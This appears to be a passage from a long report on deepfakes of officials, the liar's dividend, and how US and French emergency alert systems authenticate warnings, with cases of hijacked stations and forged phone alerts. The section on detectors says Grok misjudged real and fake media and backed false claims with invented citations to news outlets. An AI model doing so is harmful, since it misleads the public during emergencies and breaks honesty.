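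Useful evidence had to be hard for a government with a good video generator to fake. Independent reporters in the room would have been the best source. If several news organisations had filmed the official from different angles, a cover-up would have required all of them to lie and their recordings to agree. Neither Tuquero nor Chowdhury says whether reporters were present on 12 March. The café's photographs helped a little, and Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in the video to footage of the same room from September 2025. But one café is easier to pressure than several competing newsrooms, and old footage of a room could also help a forger.

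A live event would have helped if Netanyahu had answered questions about the previous hour's news or handled an object that a reporter had brought. A live broadcast is weaker proof than it used to be because a cloned voice can now answer almost at once, so having outsiders in the room matters more. A live appearance would also have been dangerous. On 15 March Iran's state news agency reported that the Revolutionary Guards had vowed to assassinate him if he was still alive, and a broadcast from a known place would have revealed his location. Reporters could instead have attended without advance notice and published after he left.

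A digitally signed original would have shown that the file came from his office and that nobody had altered it since. People who knew to expect a signature could then have noticed that the forged screenshot lacked one. But a signature would not have convinced people who thought the office itself was lying.

Chowdhury's outlet, BOOM, sent the café video to a response team at the human rights organisation WITNESS, which passed it to three independent groups. All three found no significant evidence of AI manipulation and judged it very likely authentic. BOOM published these findings on 20 March, five days after Netanyahu posted the clip, which would be too late to prevent the harm from a false evacuation rumour.

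### The liar's dividend, premise by premise

Netanyahu was telling the truth and lost by it. Sometimes the official is the one who lies. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described the liar's dividend in 2019, as Popular AI (2026), in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, recounts. Their idea can be laid out like this:

1. People can make convincing fake recordings cheaply.
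2. The public knows this.
3. When a genuine recording embarrasses someone, "that's a deepfake" is therefore a believable reply, and it takes no evidence to say it.
4. Most of the audience cannot check the recording before forming an opinion.
5. Some of them come to doubt it, and the person in the recording escapes part of the blame.
6. If the lie comes out later, the penalty is smaller than the gain.

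It follows that people with something to hide will call genuine evidence fake, and will do so more often as fakes improve.

The first two premises are now hard to dispute. The fourth is especially plausible in an emergency. If a genuine recording leaked of a county manager delaying a flood evacuation to save money, he could call it a voice clone, and residents would have to decide whom to believe as the water rose. The sixth premise has received the least attention, and it may well be false for local officials, who depend on the same few thousand people for years. Experimenters have mostly studied the fifth.

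### What the experiments found

The largest test is a set of five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, run in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some read about it, and in two of the experiments others watched the video. The researchers then showed a random subset of participants an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation, and showed the rest nothing further. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in the other the politician accused political opponents of a smear.

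When stories were written, politicians' false claims of misinformation reduced opposition to them. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that in one study, 44% of readers who saw no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a claim of misinformation.

The effect was mostly absent with video. In the first experiment, in February 2021, neither reply gained the politician significant support. In a repeat in November 2022, accusing opponents did raise support slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, among people who had watched the video, but the vaguer reply still had no effect. Greater awareness of deepfakes might explain the change, since the share of participants who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. The midterm elections, which had just taken place, might also explain it if they made people more partisan.

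Two further results make the dividend look less like a product of AI. In another of the experiments, claiming misinformation worked better than an apology, but its advantage over a plain "I never said that", which politicians have always been able to say, was too small to distinguish from chance. The gain also disappeared when participants read a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim.

A newer experiment did find the effect with genuine video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in a German sample, most of them students, a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. The researchers asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake, both written by the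 researchers.

On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians averaged 4.39 and 4.07 when they claimed the video was a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologized. These differences are large, but the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so some of the gap may exist because confessing to drunkenness at work lowered the scores. The study's own analysis supports this reading, since a stronger belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference (0.20 of 1.22 points). The earlier experiments with video compared the claim with silence, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

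Grohmann and colleagues suggest another explanation. Participants in the American experiments may have already known some of the videos and so found them harder to doubt. Participants in Grohmann and colleagues' own study had little reason to know the politicians and could not vote for them.

These experiments all measured how people feel about a politician after a scandal, not how they respond to a warning. Doubting the evidence had no consequences for the viewer, whereas a resident who doubts a genuine evacuation order may drown. That danger might make people more careful, or it might make them seize on any reason to stay home.

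### Recordings from Sudan's war

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines the war that began in Sudan in April 2023. The Sudanese Armed Forces, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, are fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Mohamed collected the most-liked comments under X posts about real, fake and allegedly fake recordings, then coded them in three passes for whether each commenter trusted the post and, if not, why.

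The published results cover two posts. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared a recording in which al-Burhan seemed to order an attack on civilians. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. Of 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. Only 10.3% of the reasons for distrust concerned AI or fabrication, while 37% concerned the presenter and his motives, so the high level of distrust doesn't show that the public was good at spotting fakes. Another 16.4% came from people who were counted as distrusting even though they accepted the recording as real and objected only to how the presenter had described it. One of them argued that the army was right to use the buildings in question.

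The other post was an actual attempt to exploit the liar's dividend. An authentic recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol speaking frankly with two other people had leaked, and in July 2023 he announced that AI had produced it. Of 105 comments, 96 (91.4%) rejected his claim and only two accepted it. Many argued that AI could not yet imitate three people talking over one another, with inside jokes and local slang. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it weakens as voice cloning improves, so other politicians may find it easier to dismiss real recordings as fake.

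Both results call for caution because people who comment are more vocal and political than people who only read, and X's algorithm had already influenced who saw the posts. Mohamed planned to include an undisputed genuine recording but reports no results for it, so there is no way to tell how much distrust an ordinary political post on X would attract.

The rumour of Hemedti's death is closer to the Netanyahu episode. Early in the war, army supporters claimed that he was dead and that every later appearance was AI-generated, a robot or a twin. Prominent politicians repeated the claim, although deepfake detection had contradicted it. Ardol drew on it in his own denial, saying that it was now easy to imitate the voices of the dead. The Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Of 378 who had seen a video of Hemedti after his supposed death, 52.6% believed it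 was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

Mohamed attributes much of this to motivated reasoning, meaning that people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. Many Sudanese wanted Hemedti dead, as punishment or in the hope that it would end the war, and a third of respondents to the Beam Reports survey said the news had made them happy. Similarly, a family that badly wants to stay in its house has a motive to find something wrong with the sheriff's video.

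### Officials who add to the doubt

Governments can encourage false rejection by calling material fake without saying which material. On 17 October 2026, protests over living costs in France turned into riots in which people damaged or looted at least 3,000 shops, according to Xinhua's *Macron slams some foreign leaders for using France's unrest* (2026). Four days later, President Emmanuel Macron spoke to reporters in Doha and criticised foreign leaders for "unacceptable" and even "stupid" comments made after AI-made fake videos and other misinformation had spread. In its Japanese-language report *マクロン氏、仏暴動を自らの選挙運動に利用する外国首脳を非難* (2026), AFP interpreted this as a reference to Donald Trump and Netanyahu, who had both blamed the riots on migrants or Islamists.

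ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026) quotes Macron as saying AI-generated images had shown "scenes that never actually happened in France". It notes that he did not say which images he meant or how he knew.

Macron had some basis for the claim. One picture that shocked many people seemed to show an elderly couple stripped to their underwear by robbers, and Theodosiou (2026) reports in *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* that detection tools identified it as synthetic. His remarks were therefore not a liar's dividend in the strict sense, and none of these reports describes him denying that the riots took place. But a vague accusation also casts doubt on genuine footage. A shopkeeper who filmed looters could not tell from his remarks whether he was calling her video a fake. Popular AI sensibly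 proposes that an official who makes such a claim should name the clip, give a method that others can repeat, and issue a correction if the claim proves wrong.

Trump made a similarly broad claim during the Iran war, writing that buildings and ships shown on fire were not burning and that AI had generated the images. Chopra mentions this alongside Trump's habit of posting AI-generated pictures of himself, such as ones showing him as a king and as Superman.

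Many governments publish synthetic media themselves. Macron posted fake videos of himself to promote an AI summit, according to the Oman Observer's *Macron uses his deepfake videos to promote AI summit*. Russia's embassy in South Africa shared an AI-generated image of the leaders of the BRICS countries, which Euronews' *Russia shares AI-generated Putin selfie as use of artificial content spreads* (2026) describes as part of a growing trend. Sudan's Sovereign Council, the country's governing body, posted an AI-made video of the Jebel Marra mountains on its official accounts. Sudanese national television shared a recording of Hemedti that a member of the public had made with AI.

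Some of this material is obviously a joke, but invented pictures of real events are more damaging. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, an official Iranian account posted an image of a child's backpack covered in blood and dust. AFP's fact-checkers found that it was very likely AI-generated. Children had really died in the strike, but anyone who wanted to deny it could now point to an apparent fake from the government reporting the deaths.

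The Citizen Lab had earlier found that an Israeli-backed campaign used AI videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. In its *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), researcher Alberto Fittarelli says the risk "cuts both ways".

Euronews cites researchers who think that official use of AI can undermine public trust. They are probably right, although none of these reports measures the effect. Either way, an emergency agency has a practical reason not to publish synthetic footage of its staff. If it never has, it can truthfully say so when someone questions a real video. It could no longer say so after publishing even one AI-made safety clip of the fire chief.

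### Detectors, viewers and chatbots

Automatic detectors gave conflicting results on the café video. One tool rated it "96.9 percent AI-generated", and doubters shared that figure. Other tools classified the video as real. GetReal Security, a detection company, found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound. The two Northwestern researchers got mixed results when they analyzed Netanyahu's videos.

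The specialists WITNESS consulted also had to interpret their tools' results. Some of the software flagged inconsistent pixels around the coffee cup, which the specialists attributed to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They said a phone's portrait mode probably caused the smooth skin and blurred background. They reached the right answer by combining many tests and overruling some of them, which a member of the public who uploads a clip to one website cannot do.

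A single clip is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that ordinary phone settings and compression can mislead a detector. An official in a disaster is likely to record under those conditions, using a phone in poor light and an app that compresses the file.

Unaided viewers are also bad at recognizing genuine recordings, much like the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' voice experiment. Grohmann and colleagues asked participants to rate how manipulated the genuine clips seemed, from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. Even people who had just read the politician's apology, which admitted that the clip was real, gave average ratings of 4.09 for one politician and 3.32 for the other. After the false deepfake claim, the averages rose to 5.21 and 4.12. The Beam Reports survey on Hemedti, in which barely half of viewers accepted a genuine video,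 gives the best indication of how people judge recordings during an actual war, although it covers only one man, about whom people had strong feelings.

Chatbots add to the problem by confidently misidentifying both real and fake media. During the unrest in Britain over a Unite the Kingdom protest, Grok wrongly called a genuine Metropolitan Police video fake, a claim that was viewed two million times. It also described a deepfake image of the Bondi Beach shooting as authentic. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* cites both cases from an Alan Turing Institute report, which recommends that chatbots warn users about such errors while an incident is unfolding. Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, told Chowdhury that Grok had also supported false claims about footage from Iran with invented citations to well-known news outlets.

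People noticed these errors because they spread, so they do not show how often Grok is right. Mohamed cites research from June 2025 that found language models were not yet ready to detect deepfake images. Models have improved a great deal since then and may now do better. But even a capable chatbot has poor evidence to work with when it is given a blurred screenshot and a thread full of people calling it fake.

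### Why a good detector still accuses genuine officials

Even an accurate detector will often be wrong when it flags a clip as fake, because most clips of officials are genuine. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 clips, 900 are genuine and 100 are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine clips would flag 90 fakes and 45 genuine clips, so a third of its flags would be wrong.

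| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clips | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Fake clips | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 135 clips, but 45 of them are genuine, so a third of its flags label an official's real statement as fake. It is much more reliable when it does not flag a clip, because only 10 of the 865 unflagged clips are fake.

The share of flagged clips that are genuine rises as fakes become rarer. Perhaps only 100 of every 10,000 clips from verified government accounts are fake. The same detector would catch 90 of those and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about 85% of the clips it flags would be genuine. Hagin follows the same logic when he asks for far stronger proof that a video on an official government account is AI-made than he would for a random TikTok clip.

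If a second detector's mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, running it on the flagged clips would clear all but two or three of the 45 genuine clips, but it would also let through 9 more fakes. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, because heavy compression can cause errors in both detectors at once.

A detector's flag is also a poor reason to ignore an evacuation order. Suppose the couple below the dam run the sheriff's video through the detector, and it flags the video as fake. If their clip resembles those in the batch of 1,000, there is still a one in three chance that the order is genuine. Leaving was the better choice even at a 2% chance, when a fake would mean only a pointless drive, so they should still leave.

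## How emergency alert systems authenticate a warning

A video of a sheriff is weak evidence that an order is genuine. Official alert systems instead check automatically where a warning came from before the public sees it. Suppose a county with a leaking dam orders an evacuation. Its emergency manager types the warning into alerting software, which sends it to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). IPAWS passes the warning to radio, television and cable companies, which interrupt their programmes through the Emergency Alert System (EAS), and to phone companies, which send it as a Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA).

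The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates US broadcasters and phone companies. The table draws mainly on the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (June 2026), an order that tightened some of the rules and proposed tightening others.

| Step | What the receiving equipment checks | What it does not check |
|---|---|---|
| County software to IPAWS | FEMA's gateway checks the sender's digital signature and permissions | Whether the danger is real, or who is at the keyboard |
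| IPAWS to a station, over the internet | The station's EAS device checks the signature that IPAWS added | The sender of an unsigned message from some other system, which the rules still allow |
| Station to station, over the air | The next station's EAS device checks the area and whether the alert is a repeat | Who sent the alert |
| Mast to phone | The phone checks whether the alert is a repeat and, on newer phones, whether it is in the target area | Whether the mast belongs to a real phone company |

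### What the county's signature proves

The county's software writes the warning in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), an international data format with separate fields for the event type, area, expiry time and instructions, so one message can supply both a television station and a phone network. More than 2,000 federal, state, local, tribal and territorial authorities use IPAWS. Each must first reach an agreement with FEMA. According to PRIA, a website that tracks federal rules, FEMA uses the application form to issue digital certificates and set permissions.

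To sign the warning, the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then encrypts the hash with a private key that only the county holds. IPAWS keeps the matching public key, which can decrypt the hash but cannot create a new signature. IPAWS decrypts the county's hash, computes its own from the text it received, and compares the two. If someone changed "leave by Hill Road" to "leave by Valley Road" on the way, the hashes would differ and the check would fail.

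IPAWS then adds its own signature to everything it sends out, and stations check that signature. A station needs only FEMA's certificate instead of 2,000 local ones, but it has to trust that FEMA checked the county properly.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key sent that exact text, but not that the warning is true. If an intruder uses an emergency manager's unlocked computer to issue a false evacuation order, the software will sign it just as it would a real one.

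### Why relayed warnings carry no signature

Stations also receive alerts by monitoring one another's broadcasts. One station broadcasts a burst of tones, an attention signal and a spoken message, and equipment at other stations picks these up and repeats them. The tones encode the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time. Each station's engineers program the equipment with the area codes it should respond to. The tones don't prove who sent them, so a false alert on one station can spread to the stations that monitor it.

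The county's signature cannot be verified after the alert is converted into tones. Digital Alert Systems (2026), a company that makes EAS equipment, explained in comments to the FCC that the signature covers the exact CAP message, while the tones carry a shortened version in which some fields have changed. A station that receives only the tones has nothing to compare the original hash with.

Adding a new signature at each relay would delay the alert, because the tones carry only about 65 bytes per second. In 2018 an FCC advisory council calculated that a signature made with a 2,048-bit key would add 8.6 seconds if the station sent it twice. If an alert passed through five stations that each added this delay, the last audience would hear it 43 seconds late. That could matter a great deal for a tornado warning, but hardly matters for a dam that may fail in three hours.

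Every relaying station would also need its own certificate, and certificates typically expire after a year. Stations renew them over the internet, which may be down during the disasters the relay is meant for. A station that missed a renewal might reject a genuine evacuation order.

Some commenters wanted the FCC to retire the relay system. NCTA, which represents cable companies, pointed out that the technology dates from the Cold War. The FCC kept it because it works when the internet and mobile networks fail. APCO, an association of public safety officials, told the commission that the system's hardened transmitters reach over 90% of the population. Keeping it seems the right choice for now, since an unsigned warning is more useful in a flood than no warning, but the most robust part of the alert system remains the easiest to forge.

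### Phone alerts in the United States and France

Phone companies mostly deliver alerts by cell broadcast, in which a mast sends one message to every compatible phone in range without using phone numbers. Nobody has to sign up, and visitors get the same warning as residents. US rules require companies to cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, with exceptions for older networks, older phones and phones with location services switched off.

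France's system, FR-Alert, sent the trial tsunami warning of January 2024. It also uses cell broadcast, and it sends text messages to phones in the area because these can reach older handsets. France and the United States differ more in who can send an alert. In France, one of about a hundred prefects usually decides, and a mayor who wants an alert has to ask. France therefore has far fewer accounts for an intruder to steal, but a mayor's request takes time, and a caller with a cloned voice could fake one. The text messages are also a weakness because they arrive in the same place as fraudulent ones.

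Both countries' phone alerts are short. US phone companies must support a 90-character version for old networks as well as the usual 360-character alerts. An invented 90-character warning about the dam might read, "Dam may fail. Leave town now by Hill Road, not Valley Road. County Emergency Management". That leaves no room to say when the dam might fail or where to find more information. The FCC has proposed retiring the shorter version, and in a 2023 test only 2.2% of devices were known to depend on it.

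Even at full length, a phone alert cannot show the sheriff, the floodwater or a sign-language interpreter, and it has little room to explain why people should leave. The lack of a face or voice to copy gives limited protection against forgery, because anyone can type official-looking prose. The wording of an alert is almost no evidence that it is genuine, so recipients depend entirely on the security of the channel.

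EAS is different because it carries a voice. Someone could attach a clone of the governor's voice to the right tones, and listeners would hear it on a familiar station.

### Hijacked stations, from zombies to racial slurs

In February 2013, television viewers in several states saw a real-looking alert warning that the dead were "rising from their graves and attacking the living", as Carr (2026) recalled in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* when the FCC adopted its new rules. Intruders had reached the stations' alerting equipment over the internet, and some stations had never changed the default passwords. The warning was too absurd to do much harm, but the intruders could have used the same access to send a believable one. False alerts about a "radiological hazard" later reached cable subscribers in Jefferson County, Washington, in a similar way.

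In 2025, attackers instead took over poorly secured equipment elsewhere in radio stations' broadcast chains and played audio that included EAS tones, a song with racial slurs and promotional material. The FCC cites news reports of attacks on a sports station in Houston and on the backup audio signal of a public radio station in Richmond, Virginia. The agency warned broadcasters on 23 November 2025, but successful attacks continued into 2026.

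A rule requiring signatures on CAP messages would not have stopped these attacks, because the intruders did not send a CAP message. They replaced the programme after the point where a station checks alerts, much as the hijackers of Russia's Mir did with their fake Putin. The intruders used the official tones, so listeners could not tell from the tones that the broadcast was not official.

Many stations had left themselves open to this kind of attack. In 2022 REC Networks, which advises small broadcasters, found 730 servers where anyone on the internet could reach the password screen of one common EAS device. In the 2023 nationwide test, about 23% of EAS units ran outdated software or no longer received regular updates.

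### Hawaii's authentic false alert

At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill". A warning officer at the state's emergency management agency had sent the alert through the proper software with valid credentials.

Federal investigators found that the mistake began when a supervisor started an unannounced drill at the change of shift by phoning the warning officers and pretending to be from US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region. The recorded script included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer, who said he had believed the attack was real, chose the live alert and confirmed it when the software prompted him.

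The agency cancelled the alert within about five minutes, which stopped the networks from repeating it but did not tell people who had already read it that it was false. A denial went out on social media after 13 minutes. The correction on phones and broadcast stations took 38 minutes, and people who had taken shelter with a phone but were not checking Twitter could have spent most of that time expecting to die. The correction was slow partly because staff had no prepared message for a false alarm and had to write one.

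Digital signatures could not have prevented Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, because the alert came from the authority it named. Hawaii afterwards required two people to take part in sending an alert. This protects well against one person's slip or panic, but less well against a convincing phone call that both people hear and neither checks. The supervisor whose call led to the 2018 alert imitated Pacific Command without AI. A stranger with a cloned voice might use the same route, and the resulting false alert would pass every technical check in the system.

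### Forged alerts on phones

Phone alerts have a different weakness at the last step. Phones receive emergency broadcasts from nearby masts without first checking that the mast belongs to a real network, and the broadcast carries no signature that the phone can check. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed under controlled conditions that commercial phones would display a forged presidential alert from a false mast. They also calculated that a few such transmitters could reach most people in a stadium. The attack works only within radio range, but a false order to evacuate a full stadium could cause a crush within minutes.

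Signing the broadcast is difficult because every phone, including those visitors bring from abroad, would need the right public keys, and the keys would need updating for as long as people kept their phones. A phone with an outdated key might hide a genuine warning. Phones could instead display unverified alerts with a caution, but then some people would ignore real ones.

In 2022 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to take steps against fake cell towers, but it dropped the proposal in June 2026. ATIS, an industry standards body, had questioned whether an attack using a fake tower could realistically succeed, and AT&T and the wireless industry association CTIA wanted international standards bodies to handle the problem. One of these bodies, 3GPP, published a study with several candidate solutions in 2023 and no update since. The FCC encouraged 3GPP to turn those solutions into practical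 recommendations.

The FCC also declined to apply its new security rules to phone alerts, citing the lack of any reported successful attack as evidence that the rules were unnecessary there. This is only limited evidence. Attacks on stations continued for more than a decade while the FCC offered mostly advice, which did not work. If the same happens with phone alerts, the FCC will adopt a rule only after someone has exploited the weakness.

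### The three security measures of June 2026

The FCC's order requires every EAS participant to do three things:

1. Replace default passwords before using equipment on air. Passwords must have at least 15 characters, contain no dictionary words and not appear on any other account or device. A station must change a password if it has reason to think someone has stolen it, and it may use another login method that is reasonably secure.
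2. Test and install manufacturers' security updates promptly.
3. Put equipment behind a firewall or a comparable barrier, so that only authorised people and devices can manage it remotely.

The measures cover EAS devices, the links between studios and transmitters, and any remotely managed equipment that handles the programme. NCTA had argued for covering only EAS equipment, but the FCC sensibly rejected this because the recent hijackers had entered through other equipment. The measures took effect on 29 September 2026, according to the rule published in the Federal Register (2026).

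The FCC put the cost at no more than $26 million a year, or about $1,000 for each of 25,800 stations, cable facilities and satellite services, assuming ten hours of work at each. It justified this by calculating that the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented a disruption of 0.00009% of the US economy. The calculation is not very informative, because almost any cost is tiny compared with a $30 trillion economy, and it includes no estimate of how many false alerts the rules would prevent. A better argument is that the measures are cheap and address the methods intruders have used.

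Small broadcasters had objected more strongly to an earlier, broader FCC proposal from 2022, which would have required every participant to write and maintain a cybersecurity risk management plan and report break-ins. National Public Radio said the cost estimate was at least ten times too low, and Native Public Media, which represents tribal stations, expected costs in the tens of thousands of dollars. The commission abandoned both requirements and also left out rules on multifactor login and replacing obsolete equipment.

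Native Public Media and others also said that small stations lacked the money and staff to manage security. The FCC refused to exempt them, saying that weak security makes them attractive targets. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) preferred to have officials contact the stations that had fallen behind. But the FCC had already urged stations in 2020, 2022 and 2025 to secure their equipment. Aaron Read, a radio engineer, told the commission that station owners either did not know about the risks or did not care, and were betting that nobody would enforce the rules. If he is right, a rule without inspections may also have little effect.

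### The proposal to authenticate alerts

Since 2018, stations have had to reject a CAP message with an invalid signature, but they may still broadcast one with no signature. The FCC allowed unsigned messages because many state and local authorities did not yet use IPAWS or sign their messages. It now proposes requiring stations to reject every CAP message that lacks a valid signature.

The FCC's detailed proposal would require authentication only for alerts that arrive as Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) messages, although an FCC news release (2026) describes it as requiring "the authentication of all alerts before they are transmitted". For alerts relayed over the air, the commission only asks about feasibility, delay and cost. Those questions matter because the National Weather Service, which originates the vast majority of Emergency Alert System (EAS) alerts, also sends them by radio.

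For CAP messages, the change looks fairly easy. The FCC expects software updates for this and several related changes to cost at most $13 million, or roughly $500 per participant, and would give stations twelve months to comply. The main worry is that stations might reject genuine warnings. In the 2023 nationwide test, only 23 of 20,682 participants, about one in 900, reported signature problems when receiving the alert. Because the test used a properly signed alert from IPAWS, it does not show how many state or local systems still send unsigned messages, which would no longer get through.

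Digital Alert Systems supports the proposal and wants each state to list its non-IPAWS systems before the rule takes effect. It also wants plans for handling expired certificates and stolen keys without returning to unsigned messages. The company would gain from some of its recommendations, since it sells the equipment and has its own version of the technology it recommends for relayed alerts, but its arithmetic is easy to check.

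The company suggests sending an 86-byte block of data, including a 64-byte signature, after the existing tones. The station would send the block three times in case of interference. At 65 bytes per second, the 258 bytes would take about four seconds, or slightly longer with the spacing between blocks. Five relays would then add about 20 seconds instead of 43. Older receivers would still read the original tones.

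The block would also include the year, which today's tones leave out. Without it, equipment could mistake a recording of an old alert for a current one. Stations would store the necessary keys in advance, so they could check an alert without an internet connection.

Sage, another equipment company, told the FCC that every station and alerting authority would need its own signature to keep the system's present capabilities. Digital Alert Systems proposes more limited credentials. A relay station could certify that it had received a valid CAP message and converted it correctly, but its credential would not allow it to originate alerts. This would reduce the damage from a stolen key, although someone would still have to issue and replace thousands of credentials.

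The proposed signature covers the tones but not the spoken message. An attacker might keep genuine signed tones and replace the message, perhaps with a clone of the governor's voice telling people to stay at home. The FCC asks whether the audio would remain vulnerable to such manipulation, and under this design it apparently would. Signing the audio too would be difficult, because each relay can alter the sound slightly and any alteration changes the hash.

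The commission also asks whether signatures should withstand future quantum computers, which may be able to break today's compact ones. Quantum-resistant signatures would be very hard to use at the present transmission speed. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum attack, is 2,420 bytes and would take 37 seconds to send once.

Signing messages does not secure the equipment that reads them. Digital Alert Systems, whose devices had vulnerabilities identified in federal advisories in 2013 and 2022, makes this point. It wants the FCC to require secure design and authenticated updates before certifying any EAS product. In its June order, the FCC had instead placed the main responsibility on stations.

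A separate proposal would let stations run EAS as software on ordinary computers instead of on a dedicated box. Software is easier to update, but the FCC thinks its network connections may make it more vulnerable to attack. The proposal would require stations to keep the software on site and to repair faults or switch to a backup within 72 hours, instead of the current 60 days. NAB supports EAS software but opposes shortening the repair period for now, according to Stine's *NAB Backs Most Proposed EAS Changes at FCC* (2026). Radio Ink's *Broadcasters, Sage Urge FCC To Keep Software EAS Voluntary* (2026) reports that NAB, state broadcasters' associations and Sage again addressed software, authentication and repair deadlines in their replies.

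### One number for every copy of an alert

The FCC also wants each alert to carry a universal identifier, so that phones can recognise copies of the same message. Phones already suppress duplicates, but each phone company uses its own numbering, and one company uses different numbers on different generations of its network. A phone that moves between networks can therefore show the same alert twice. The FCC suspects that this caused some of the repeated alerts during the Los Angeles fires of 2025. It suggests deriving a short identifier from the long one that IPAWS already assigns.

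An identifier would help authentication indirectly. People who receive the same evacuation order three times may wonder whether the system is faulty or has been hacked, and some will switch alerts off. The identifier would also help engineers trace an alert that reached a station by several routes.

Digital Alert Systems warns that equipment must not suppress an alert because of an unauthenticated identifier. Otherwise, a forger could send a message with the same identifier as a real warning, and stations might discard the real one as a duplicate. The company also wants separate identifiers for the incident and for each message about it. Without them, equipment might treat a correction, like the one Hawaii sent after its false alarm, as a repeat of the original alert and hide it.

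The FCC estimates that all its proposed changes to phone alerts, including this one, would cost the industry up to $39.5 million once.

Replies to all these proposals were due by 29 September 2026, according to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026). Even if the commission adopted the CAP rule quickly, the twelve-month period means stations would not have to comply before late 2027. A nationwide EAS test on 17 November ran without major technical problems, according to initial reports in Langan's *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups* (2026). The result is encouraging for delivery, but a routine test of a genuine alert does not show whether stations would reject a forged one.

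### When the fake is somewhere else

Most of the recorded fakes of officials did not involve an alert system. If a deepfake of a sheriff cancelling an evacuation appears on Facebook, IPAWS will not detect or remove it. The county can, however, send a second alert: "Evacuation order still in force. Video of sheriff cancelling it is fake. Leave now by Hill Road." The message would go to phones in the danger area whether or not their owners follow the county online, and no social media company would decide who sees it.

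The county first has to know that the video exists, and staff in the Philippines may have taken days to notice the fake Marcos recording. The alert would also spread the false claim to people who had not heard it. If the county sent an alert for every hoax, residents might start to ignore alerts or turn them off, which US phones allow for all except national alerts. It makes sense to save these corrections for fakes that could change what people do in the next few hours.

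An alert also loses its protection once someone copies it. A forger can fake a screenshot of a phone alert in a few minutes and post it, much as someone did with the supposed statement from Netanyahu's office. A resident who sees it but received no alert cannot be sure that it is false. Her phone may have been off or just outside the target area, or she may have arrived after the last transmission. In 2021 AT&T repeated alerts every minute, while Verizon repeated them only once. The FCC is considering whether to require participating companies to repeat an alert at least once a minute until it expires. It wants to reach people who enter the area late, but the change would also make a silent phone somewhat better evidence that no alert exists.

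No alert will persuade people who think the county itself is lying. For everyone else, an alert's value depends partly on how consistently the county uses the system. If the county sometimes cancels evacuations by phone alert and sometimes only in a video, a fake video announcing a cancellation is believable. If it has told residents that every cancellation will also come as a phone alert, and has kept to that, the couple below the dam have good reason to keep driving when a Facebook video shows the sheriff telling them to turn back but no phone alert has arrived.

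## Recognising an official account, website or caller

The couple below the dam still have to go online for details a phone alert leaves out, and an impostor there can copy the county's name, seal and photographs in a few minutes. Some signs of identity are harder to copy because someone is supposed to have checked who is using them.

| Sign | Who checks identity | What it proves | How it fails |
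|---|---|---|---|
| Blue check mark on X, as sold since 2022 | X, which in 2023 confirmed only a phone number | Someone subscribed | Impostors can subscribe too |
| Grey check mark on X | X | X accepted the account as a government's | Many genuine agencies have lacked one |
| Website ending in .gov | CISA, which runs the domain | A US government body registered the name | People overlook the ending, or trust it in the wrong place |
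| Registered sender name on a text message | A national register, where one exists | A known organisation owns the name | Forgers use another app or a false phone mast |
| Link from the agency's own website | The agency | Whoever runs the website vouches for the account | An intruder on the website can add a link to a fake |

Any of these signs can mislead people after someone hijacks an official channel. For example, an intruder who takes over the county's account also gets its check mark.

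### How Twitter's check mark lost its meaning

Until November 2022, a blue check mark on Twitter, now X, meant that the company had confirmed who ran the account. During a California wildfire in 2017, unrelated posts swamped a hashtag that people were using to follow the fire. Such problems led Twitter to verify government accounts and give them more prominence, according to Scientific American's *Twitter Chaos Endangers Public Safety, Emergency Managers Warn*.

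After buying Twitter, Elon Musk said its old verification marks divided users into "lords & peasants", and he began selling the same blue mark to anyone for $8 a month. An account with the National Weather Service's name and logo soon had one. Its handle was @NWSGOV, while the real service uses @NWS, and readers had to open the full profile to learn that it was a new parody account.

Most of the early fake accounts were jokes or protests, and Twitter removed them fairly quickly, but people had already shared screenshots. The drug company Eli Lilly took about an hour to disown a post from one of them. Kate Hutton, an emergency manager in Seattle, told Scientific American that emergency managers generally don't have that much time.

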